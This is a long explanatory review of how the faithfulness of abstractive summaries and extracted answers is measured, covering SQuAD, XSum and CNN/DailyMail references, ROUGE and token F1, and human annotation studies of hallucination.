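# Measuring the faithfulness of abstractive summaries and generated answers: XSum, SQuAD-style references and annotation choices

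## SQuAD answers, XSum summaries and what it means to be grounded

Summarisation and question-answering systems start from a source text and produce something shorter, either a summary of the source or an answer to a question about it. An extractive system assembles its output from words copied out of the source, while an abstractive system writes in new words and may restate or combine what the source says, or draw inferences from it. An output is faithful to its source, or grounded in it, when the source fully supports it. Anything in the output that the source does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true.

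Researchers usually grade summarisation and question-answering systems by automatically counting the words that an output shares with a reference, which is a summary or answer written by a person. This count can only measure faithfulness if the reference is itself faithful to the source. In the widely used Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every reference answer is a span of text copied from the source. In XSum, short for "extreme summarisation" and also widely used, every reference is the sentence that originally introduced the source text, and it often contains facts that the source lacks.

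### Answers copied from a passage

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* from 536 articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page). They cut the articles into 23,215 paragraphs, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote up to five questions on each. The instructions encouraged the crowdworkers to use their own words, and the interface repeated this above every paragraph and disabled copy and paste. They answered each question by highlighting the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it, and could not type an answer of their own. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For a paragraph on rain, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity", a word from the paragraph's first sentence.

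Because workers highlight their answers in the passage, they cannot give an answer whose words the passage lacks. To ground an answer, the passage must also entail it, meaning that if the passage is true, the answer must be true too. Here, the passage has to entail that gravity causes precipitation to fall. SQuAD relies on the workers' reading for this, which was good but not perfect. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 examples by hand and put 6.1% in a category for questions with more than one possible answer or with a crowdworker's answer they disagreed with.

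The second version of SQuAD distinguishes copying from entailment. Every question in the original had an answer in its passage, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the passage supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 questions, written by crowdworkers, that a paragraph seems to answer but does not. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty, which the paragraph says banned hunting right and gray whales. The same sentence mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and a system that doesn't check for support can wrongly copy that name as its answer. It should abstain because the paragraph never names the treaty.

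The best system tested scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. Roughly half of the system's wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answers that annotators had marked in the passage. An extractive answer can therefore be unfaithful when it takes its words from the source but makes a claim the source doesn't support. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since the researchers inspected 100 "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 had an answer.

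SQuAD comes with two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is all or nothing:

exact match = 1 if the answer equals any one of the reference answers, otherwise 0

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats both texts as unordered bags of words and combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

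token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

Each question in SQuAD's development and test sets has at least three human answers. The evaluation script computes F1 against each answer, keeps the highest score, and then averages over all questions. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 on both exact match and F1, and any other response scores 0.

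Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system answers "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Ignoring "the", the reference has four words and the answer has two, both of which are in the reference, so token F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. People scored against one another in the original dataset reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mainly because they highlighted a bit more or less of what was mostly the same answer. Exact match is somewhat too strict even for copied answers, and it works less well when a system answers in its own words.

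### Summaries taken from the top of a news story

In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum, a dataset designed to discourage copying from the source. BBC news stories open with a one-sentence summary, usually written by the same journalist and labelled in the web page's code. The researchers collected 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, removed this sentence from each to use as the reference, and kept the rest as the source. Sources average 431 words and references 23. The dataset is split into 204,045 pairs for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing.

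The journalist wrote the XSum reference as an opening for people who were about to read the article, not as a summary of the text that serves as the source. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) stress in *What is this Article about?* that it is the first sentence readers see, often in bold, and that they read it together with the article. News writers put the full name, the office, the place and the date in the opening sentence. The body doesn't need to repeat these details, and if it doesn't, cutting the opening removes them from the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the same explanation for the true but unsupported details in XSum references. Their annotators found hallucinations in about three quarters of the references they read.

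Researchers still use XSum. *ELF* (2026), which presents a new language model, prints an XSum article about the Labour Party's 2015 leadership contest. The article text refers to "Ms Cooper" and "Mr Corbyn", as British news copy does after first giving people's full names. The sentence that introduces them as Yvette Cooper and Jeremy Corbyn became the reference summary.

CNN/DailyMail, the other news dataset that comes up constantly in this field, stays closer to the wording of its articles. It began as a reading test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 stories from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both sites print a few bullet points alongside each story, and the researchers turned these into questions by blanking out one name or other entity at a time. They discarded any question whose missing entity did not occur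 in the article, so the answers, as in SQuAD, were present in the source. A year later, *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) restored all the bullets to their original order and treated each story's set as a summary. The earlier filter did not ensure that the articles supported these summaries, because it had checked only one entity per question, never a whole bullet. The articles average 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the summaries 56, in three or four sentences, according to *Get To The Point* (2017).

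Hermann and colleagues called these bullets abstractive because they do not simply copy sentences. Narayan and colleagues called them mostly extractive. The labels differ partly because they depend on what the bullets are compared with. About 17% of the words in CNN and DailyMail summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 36% in XSum. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are about 54% and 83%, and for runs of four words, they are 80% and 98%. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) accordingly uses the two datasets as its extractive-leaning and abstractive-leaning cases.

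However, new wording does not prove that a summary contains new facts. In the reference from the example Narayan and colleagues use to introduce XSum, a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The source has "a young girl" instead of "a child" and "a small recreational plane" instead of "a light aircraft", and both changes are ordinary paraphrase. The word "Portugal" does not appear in the source, but the beach is south-west of Lisbon, so anyone who knows where Lisbon is will infer the country. The novelty percentages count all of these together with details that a reader could not recover from the source.

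### Counting shared words

Two good summaries of the same article seldom match word for word, so exact match is useless for summarisation. The standard score is ROUGE, a family of overlap measures. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined its main member, ROUGE-N, as recall over n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary / all n-grams in the reference

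Pure recall favours long summaries, and papers on XSum normally report an F1 version that also takes the summary's length into account:

ROUGE-N F1 = 2 × shared n-grams / (n-grams in summary + n-grams in reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

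ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × length of that series / (words in summary + words in reference)

Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The second reverses who died. If the program treats "kill" and "killed" as different words, both candidates get the same ROUGE-1 score, and they also get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, which is still high for a sentence that names the wrong victim.

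With a single reference, ROUGE-1 F1 is the same fraction as SQuAD's token F1, apart from small differences between the programs. SQuAD's drops articles, while ROUGE programs often reduce words to their stems, so that "elected" matches "election". The more important difference is in the references. A SQuAD reference is a piece of the source that a person picked out as the answer, so an answer that matches it word for word is grounded in the source. An XSum reference isn't guaranteed to be grounded, so a summary can match it perfectly and still contain things that the source does not support.

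### The Goldsmith article

Maynez and colleagues work through an XSum article that illustrates most of these points. In October 2015, Britain's Conservative Party chose Zac Goldsmith, a member of parliament, as its candidate for mayor of London. The BBC's *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* opens with "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ...". XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary. The source starts with the next sentence, which calls him only "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP" because the article has already named him.

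Goldsmith's name appears later in the source, so a system can recover it, but the year is never given. The closest the source comes is a remark that the current mayor, Boris Johnson, "will step down next year". DW's *Housing crisis tops London's mayoral race* (2015) dates the selection to 2 October 2015, which makes "next year" 2016, but a reader has to get that date from outside the source. The "2016" in the reference is therefore correct, but still a hallucination by the definition above.

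Content is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not it is in the source. An intrinsic hallucination misstates or wrongly combines material from the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the source. The "2016" example is extrinsic and factual. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, raters see the article and the summary, mark each unsupported span of text, and label it as intrinsic or extrinsic.

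One short summary can contain several hallucinations, both intrinsic and extrinsic. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes a summary about a campaign to buy a Welsh woodland. The summary's "1,000 acres" is extrinsic because nothing in the source corresponds to it, though it might well be true. "Has been launched" is intrinsic because the launch is still to come in the source. The £1m target is also intrinsic, because in the source £50,000 has already been given and a further £750,000 is needed.

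These definitions are hard to apply in borderline cases. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrase and anything that a reader can infer from the source. Yet they count "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination when an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting them. It is hard to see why a reader may supply Lisbon's country but not Obama's job. Annotators have to decide which inferences to allow, and their decision affects the hallucination rate they report.

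Five models of the time produced summaries of the Goldsmith article. One is the pointer-generator, an older neural network that can copy words from the source. Another is the convolutional network that XSum's makers built for the dataset. The other three are transformers, the design behind current language models. Two of these, GPT and BERT, were pretrained on large amounts of general text before they were trained on XSum.

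| Model | Content of its summary | ROUGE-1 | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" is the new mayor of London | 45.7 | "Nigel" (extrinsic); the party and the election win (intrinsic) |
| Convolutional network | "Former London mayoral candidate" Goldsmith will stand for mayor | 50.0 | "Former" candidate (intrinsic) |
| Transformer, XSum training only | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is the candidate for next mayor | 35.3 | "Former" mayor (intrinsic) |
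| GPT | Conservative MP "Zac Goldwin" seeks to be Labour's candidate in 2016 | 42.4 | "Goldwin" (extrinsic, false); Labour (intrinsic); "2016" (extrinsic, true) |
| BERT | Goldsmith will contest the London mayoral election | 66.7 | None |

The pointer-generator's summary gets the man's party, his name and the event wrong. In it, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" is elected as the new mayor of London "to elect a new Conservative MP". UKIP was a rival party, which the article mentions because Goldsmith hoped to win over its supporters. "Nigel" presumably comes from the training data, since UKIP's actual leader was Nigel Farage. Goldsmith had won a party primary, not the mayoral election.

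The summary still scores 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. It has 19 words and the reference has 16. After stemming, they share eight: "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the", "London", "mayor", "elect" and "Conservative". The score is therefore 2 × 8 / (19 + 16), or 45.7%. The false claims lower it mainly by making the summary longer. The ROUGE-2 score is much lower, at 6.1, because the two sentences share only one pair of adjacent words, "has been", and not because ROUGE-2 measures factual errors.

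ROUGE ranks the one faithful summary, BERT's, highest. But inserting "2016" before "London" would make that summary less faithful and still raise its ROUGE-1 from 66.7 to 71.4 and its ROUGE-2 from 40.0 to 53.8, because the reference contains the year and ROUGE is calculated without the source. Training on XSum also encourages such additions. A model learns to make the reference sentences probable, and when these repeatedly include years, first names and job titles that the source lacks, it learns to supply them too. GPT supplied the correct year but the wrong surname in the same sentence.

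Maynez and colleagues report no consensus among researchers on whether the correct guess is a fault, and side with those who accept a hallucination if it is factual and improves the summary. That seems reasonable for a reader who wants to know about London politics, but less so for one who wants to know what is in the document, because nothing in the summary distinguishes the correct "2016" from the incorrect "Nigel".

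Copying whole sentences is the surest way to stay faithful, but it scores badly on XSum. Narayan and colleagues found that the first sentence of the remaining article gets a ROUGE-1 of 16.3, compared with 40.7 for the opening four sentences of a DailyMail story. Even the best single sentence in each XSum article, chosen by comparison with the reference, averages only 29.8. The pointer-generator scored about the same, averaging 30.0 on the 500 XSum articles that Maynez and colleagues sampled, even though one of its summaries wrongly called Nigel Goldsmith the mayor of London.

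## Human annotation of abstractive and near-extractive summaries

The Goldsmith reference, with its unsupported "2016", is typical of XSum. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test set and asked annotators to compare each with five summaries: the BBC reference and the outputs of four of the models that summarised the Goldsmith article. They left out GPT because it had scored poorly on ROUGE. Three annotators checked each of the 2,500 summaries. All the annotators were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies on other articles. They were told to mark intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations and to ignore the quality of the summary.

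The researchers then labeled a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common, and as faithful otherwise. The intrinsic and extrinsic columns below use the same rule for each type of hallucination separately, so a summary can appear in both.

| Summary written by | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) | Faithful (%) | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
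| BBC journalist (reference) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | 0.71 |
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, XSum training only | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 0.67 |

Fleiss's kappa measures how much the annotators agreed beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Here it measures whether they gave each word the same label (faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic). Values around 0.7 mean they largely agreed on which words the article did not support.

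The references have an overall rate of 76.9%, which is in the middle of the models' range and slightly worse than the rates for BERT and the pointer-generator. They differ clearly from the models only in the intrinsic column. Journalists rarely misrepresented what was in the article, but they added to it in nearly three quarters of their sentences. The models made additions about as often but misrepresented the article more than twice as often.

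These rates also depend on how the annotators' marks are combined. For a later round of checks, Maynez and colleagues collected every model summary with at least one marked hallucination, which came to 1,869 out of 2,000. The unanimous rule in the table gives only about 1,530. The larger number presumably includes summaries that only one or two annotators had marked. If so, counting any single annotator's mark would raise the models' average hallucination rate from 77% to 93%.

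Which system looks worse also depends on whether one counts summaries or words. The pointer-generator had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BERT (63.3% against 64.1%), but its marked spans were longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1, and annotators marked 30% more words as extrinsic in its summaries (12,075 against 9,302).

### How many of the additions were true

In the second round, three annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 summaries was true. They could use the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as factual only if they found support for everything in it, and a contradiction with the article made it false. Maynez and colleagues again required all three to agree.

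Few hallucinated summaries were factual. Of all BERT's summaries, 73.1% were hallucinated and 7.8% were hallucinated but factual, so about 11% of its hallucinated summaries were factual. The same share was 7% for the convolutional network, 6% for the transformer without pretraining and 3% for the pointer-generator. Pretraining probably explains BERT's higher share.

Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of BERT's hallucinations are erroneous, but the full results in their appendix show 89.3%, or 89.7% for extrinsic hallucinations alone. Their results do support the same claim about extrinsic hallucinations in general, since about 94% of the summaries containing them were erroneous across the four models together.

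However, "erroneous" is a strong word for this result, because it covers every summary that the three annotators did not unanimously call true, including any for which one of them failed to find evidence. This probably matters little, since kappa for these judgements was 0.88 to 0.91. It matters more that they judged each summary as a whole. A summary with the correct year and the wrong surname, like GPT's on Goldsmith, counts as erroneous, and the statistics leave out the correct year it added. The results therefore show that about a ninth of BERT's unfaithful summaries were entirely true, but not what share of its added details were true.

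The researchers did not check the references in this round because they presumed that the journalists had their facts right. If so, BERT's summaries and the BBC references contain hallucinations at similar rates, but almost all of BERT's are false, while those in the references are true.

### Learning from unsupported references

If models trained on XSum hallucinate because they imitate its references, then removing the unsupported words from the training signal should help. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested this. They trained a detector on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez's annotators had marked, and used it to flag unsupported words in XSum's training references. They then trained a summariser called BART on 50,000 examples with a modified objective:

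objective = sum over the words of the reference of M × log p(word | article, earlier words of the reference)

M is 0 for flagged words and 1 for all others. Flagged words remain in the model's context, but the model is no longer trained to produce them.

Seven annotators then judged summaries of 50 test articles. On average, 46.5% of them called a summary from the modified training factual, compared with 37.4% for ordinary training. An older method, loss truncation, which discards the training examples that the model predicts worst, reached 39.1%. So the references seem to cause part of the problem, although more than half of the judgements were still that a summary was not factual. One reason may be that the detector missed about one unsupported word in six. Another is that the summariser started from a version already trained on XSum, so the new training had to undo some of what it had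 learned. Also, in 100 BART summaries that the researchers examined by hand, 40% of the errors were intrinsic. They attribute these mostly to how the model combines information from distant parts of an article, which masking does not address.

Large language models can pick up the same habit from a handful of examples, without retraining. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) studied Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It received a faithfulness score of 0.97 when given only an XSum article and a request for a one-sentence summary, where 1 means that annotators judged every summary faithful. The score fell to 0.77 when the prompt also included five XSum articles with their reference summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, adding five examples from that dataset only lowered the score from 0.99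 to 0.98.

This comparison makes it likely that the XSum references, rather than the longer prompt, reduced faithfulness. Two smaller instruction-trained models also became less faithful on XSum, one dropping from 0.96 to 0.85 and the other from 0.81 to 0.63. The size of the drop may be specific to these examples, because the researchers used a single set of five short articles and chose the XSum ones by hand.

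Unsupported references also distort scores. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues ranked their systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings of faithfulness, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.27 on XSum, where systems that matched the references better tended to be rated less faithful.

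The researchers then hired freelance writers to summarise some of the same articles. When they recalculated ROUGE-L against the new summaries, its relationship with faithfulness became clearly positive. The formula had not changed, so most of the error in ranking these systems came from the original references.

### FRANK and the difference between two datasets

Maynez and colleagues expected their finding to extend to datasets with longer summaries, because longer summaries are harder to write. CNN/DailyMail offers a test because its summaries are longer, though they are also more extractive. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, annotated summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum using the same procedure. They took 250 articles from each dataset, with summaries by five models for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, or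 2,250 summaries in total. They use "factual" for what this report calls faithful, since they judge summaries against the article alone.

Three crowdworkers read each summary sentence by sentence, decided whether each sentence had an error and, if so, chose its type from a list. The examples below come from a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019, five years after an outbreak. The text also covers the start of trials for a COVID-19 vaccine.

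| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word has the wrong antecedent, or none | "They" say a vaccine is unlikely this year, with no earlier mention of scientists |
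| Discourse link | The order or logical connection of statements | Scientists run human trials and then sequence the virus's DNA |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too broken to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Out-of-article errors are the same as extrinsic hallucinations. The first five types mostly subdivide intrinsic hallucinations, while Maynez and colleagues recorded incoherent text separately from hallucination.

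A sentence counted as wrong if most annotators found an error in it, and one wrong sentence made the whole summary count as wrong. By this rule, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries were wrong. If anything, these figures understate the gap, because a CNN/DailyMail summary has about three sentences that could contain an error, while an XSum summary has only one. The longer summaries were not less faithful, though Maynez and colleagues had expected them to be.

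The pointer-generator shows the contrast best because Pagnoni and colleagues report results for it on both datasets. It made errors in 26.5% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, where it often copies whole sentences, and in 96.9% of its XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail it did about as well as two pretrained models, BART (23.8%) and a BERT-based model (27.2%), while two other older models without pretraining made errors in 62.6% and 74.8% of their summaries. On XSum, even a pretrained BERT-based model made errors in 83.7% of its summaries.

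The most common errors also differed, with entity and coreference errors leading on CNN/DailyMail and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. The share of out-of-article errors ranged across models from 34% to 45% on XSum and from 4% to 17% on CNN/DailyMail. This fits the idea that models learn from XSum's references to add information that isn't in the article.

FRANK's XSum outputs came from the same four models that Maynez and colleagues had studied. The models' hallucination rates were 73% to 79% under the earlier procedure and 84% to 97% in FRANK. FRANK required only a majority of annotators to agree on an error, while the earlier procedure required all of them to agree, and FRANK also counts meaningless sentences as errors, so neither set of figures is the models' true rate.

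Agreement in FRANK was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 for whether a sentence had an error and 0.39 for the type of error among sentences that all three annotators had rejected. The majority verdict agreed well with an expert's, at 0.86 on 201 items. The crowdworkers had particular trouble with coreference. When two of them marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all 69.7% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and does not notice that the summary never identifies them. The CNN/DailyMail rates may therefore be somewhat too low.

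### Whether faithfulness is just copying

FRANK cannot isolate the effect of copying, because the datasets also differ in how well the articles support the references. Other studies looked more directly for a trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering metric, reports that factual errors become more frequent as models write more abstractive sentences. A summariser that appears to have become more faithful may therefore just be copying more.

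To separate faithfulness from copying, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed measuring "effective faithfulness", which is how much more faithful a system is than an ordinary model that copies as much. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that occur in the source. They used Gigaword, where the task is to write a news headline from an article's first sentence, and WikiHow, which pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. They rejected XSum because its references contain too many hallucinations, and CNN/DailyMail because its references are too extractive.

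The researchers sorted the training examples into quarters by the coverage of their references and trained a separate BART model on each quarter. These four control models include nothing designed to improve faithfulness. Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, coverage and faithfulness were 50.3% and 71.8% for the model trained on the most abstractive quarter, 60.6% and 79.5% for the second, 73.6% and 86.7% for the third, and 86.9% and 89.2% for the most extractive. These points form a curve showing how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of copying.

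The table compares other systems, including Goyal and Durrett's method of masking unsupported words, with this curve. Straight lines connect neighbouring control models on the curve.

| System (Gigaword) | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Control curve at same coverage (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART, all training data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
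| Masking of unsupported words | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

On Gigaword, loss truncation and masking were both more faithful than ordinary BART, but both also copied more, and neither rose above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying. The Gigaword results do not fully support this, because masking raised coverage by 2.1 points, which corresponds to only about 0.4 points of faithfulness on this part of the curve, while faithfulness rose by 3.0. The finding that neither method outperformed a plain model trained on a well-chosen quarter of the data is more secure. On WikiHow, masking did rise above the curve.

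The control models also differ in more than how much they copy. References with high coverage contain fewer new words, so choosing them probably also removes many unsupported details from training. That would explain why the model from the third quarter was more faithful than ordinary BART even though it copied slightly less. With only 200 articles, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

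The selector, the researchers' own system, takes the summaries from all four control models, discards those that an automatic classifier scores as unfaithful, and keeps the most abstractive of the rest. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than ordinary BART's and copied much less. When the researchers replaced the classifier with the human judgements, they reached 98.0% faithfulness at a coverage of 63.6%. For nearly every article, then, at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary, and often not the one that copied most. Copying makes faithfulness easier, but these models often produced faithful summaries without relying on it, and the difficulty was in identifying which summaries were faithful.

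### Copied sentences that mislead

A summary copied entirely from its source can still be unfaithful. SQuAD's unanswerable questions showed that a system can copy a phrase and give it as the answer to the wrong question. A summary made of whole sentences can fail in a similar way, because each sentence loses its context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 extractive systems. Four annotators with training in language technology, two of whom co-wrote the paper, spent about three months labelling them. Two people labelled each summary separately and then resolved their disagreements.

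One of the articles says that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top, but that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish. It then says "that's why" an Indian army team plans to climb up and collect some of it. An extractive system copied the sentences about the failed climbers and the army team but skipped the text about rubbish between them, so in its summary the team is going because most climbers fail. Another system, which copies parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that they died cleaning up, although the article says they died trying to reach the peak.

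The annotators found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%:

| Problem | Summaries | Does the source still entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase points to the wrong thing | 63 (3.9%) | No |
| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear antecedent | 247 (15.4%) | Yes |
| A connection between statements is false | 18 (1.1%) | No |
| A connection is left hanging, as when a summary opens with "But" | 171 (10.7%) | Yes |
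| The selection misleads in some other way | 79 (4.9%) | Yes |

The 30.3% is the rate of what the researchers call broad unfaithfulness. Only two of the five problems produce a summary that the source does not entail, and they affect at most 81 summaries, or 5.1%, which is the relevant figure under a strict definition of hallucination. FRANK's definition lies between the two because it counts a pronoun without an antecedent as an error. Adding those cases gives at most 328 summaries, or 20.5%, not far below FRANK's 23.8% for BART. Whether extractive summaries are much safer than those of a good abstractive model therefore depends heavily on whether such pronouns count as errors.

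The last category was the most subjective. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator called misleading, both annotators agreed on only 79, and the researchers counted only those. One such summary could lead readers to think that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

The simplest system, which copies the first three sentences of the article, had the fewest problems, since an article's opening usually makes sense by itself. The two worst were "oracle" systems, which pick the sentences or parts of sentences that give the highest ROUGE score against the reference. They often take material from the middle of the article, where sentences depend more on the surrounding text. Optimising for overlap with the reference can therefore make a summary more misleading, even on CNN/DailyMail and even when every word is copied from the source.

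### XSum references against language models

By 2022, language models could summarise news from an instruction alone, without imitating a dataset's references. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared an instruction-trained GPT-3 with BRIO, a model specialised for XSum, and T0, which was trained on many tasks including XSum. To avoid articles that GPT-3 might have been trained on, they used 100 BBC stories from the spring and early summer of 2022. Three British residents chose the best and worst summaries of each story, with ties allowed.

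By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 57% of the articles, T0's for 30% and BRIO's for 20%. BRIO's was the worst for 56%, often because annotators found misleading or incorrect information in it. On 500 articles from the XSum test set, however, BRIO had a ROUGE-L of 41.0 and GPT-3 only 20.6.

This study is only indirect evidence about the XSum references because its participants did not rate them. It also did not control for copying. About 16% of the words in GPT-3's BBC summaries were new, compared with 25% in BRIO's. BRIO was at a disadvantage because it was trained on articles without their opening sentence. When given complete articles, it produced obvious junk about 30% of the time, and the researchers had to replace those outputs by hand.

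Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues took 100 articles from each dataset's validation set and paid three crowdworkers to rate every summary, including the references. The workers marked each summary as faithful or not and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

| Summary of XSum articles | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum reference | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
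| BRIO, trained on XSum | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references in prompt | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The XSum references came last in all three columns. Their faithfulness score of 0.37 is higher than the 23.1% that Maynez and colleagues found, but it is an average of individual votes on whole summaries, whereas the 23.1% is the share of summaries in which annotators found no unsupported words. The CNN/DailyMail references scored much higher, at 0.84, though still below Instruct Davinci's 0.99.

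These results do not mean that the model summarised better than people can. The freelance writers, who were asked to summarise the article for a newsletter, scored 0.93 for faithfulness across the two datasets, close to the model's 0.98. Their summaries had one advantage over the BBC references, because the researchers restored the opening sentence that XSum removes.

Six people compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's. They preferred the two equally often overall, but hardly agreed with one another on individual pairs. The model's summaries were much more extractive, with copied passages averaging 12.1 words compared with 2.1 in the freelancers' summaries, so some of the model's near-perfect faithfulness may again reflect copying.

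Newer models have not simply extended this lead. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They did not use XSum, which they consider likely to be in many models' training data. Their five datasets cover Chinese fiction, science news, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded academic talks, and European Union law in 24 languages. Three crowdworkers rated each summary without knowing who had written it.

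Annotators ranked the human reference above a given model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On a scale of 1 to 5, the references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on coherence. When the researchers commissioned new summaries that no model could have seen, the human lead on faithfulness and informativeness grew.

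These results do not show that models became less faithful between 2023 and 2026, because the newer study used longer, more difficult documents and better references. Its average ratings on a five-point scale also cannot be read as a hallucination rate, the share of summaries that contain something unsupported. Checking a summary against a long work of fiction is much harder than checking it against a 431-word news story, so annotators may have missed errors on both sides.

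Liu and colleagues also ran automatic fact-checks that split each summary into individual claims. When these checks used only the source document, the human references scored below the models' average on only one of the five datasets, science news, which reproduced the XSum pattern. Its references are news reports about research papers, written for the general public, and they include explanations that the papers lack. When the checks could also use outside knowledge, the references scored above the models' average.

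## Annotation studies of true facts missing from the source

Liu and colleagues' two fact-checks scored the same summaries and differed only in how they treated statements that are true but absent from the source. Researchers disagree about whether such statements are faults, and several groups have given them a separate label instead of taking a position.

### Whether a true addition is a fault

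Maynez and colleagues accept a hallucination if it is factual and improves the summary. They start from the observation that people naturally bring in what they already know when they restate a document in their own words. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience reflects an understanding of that audience.

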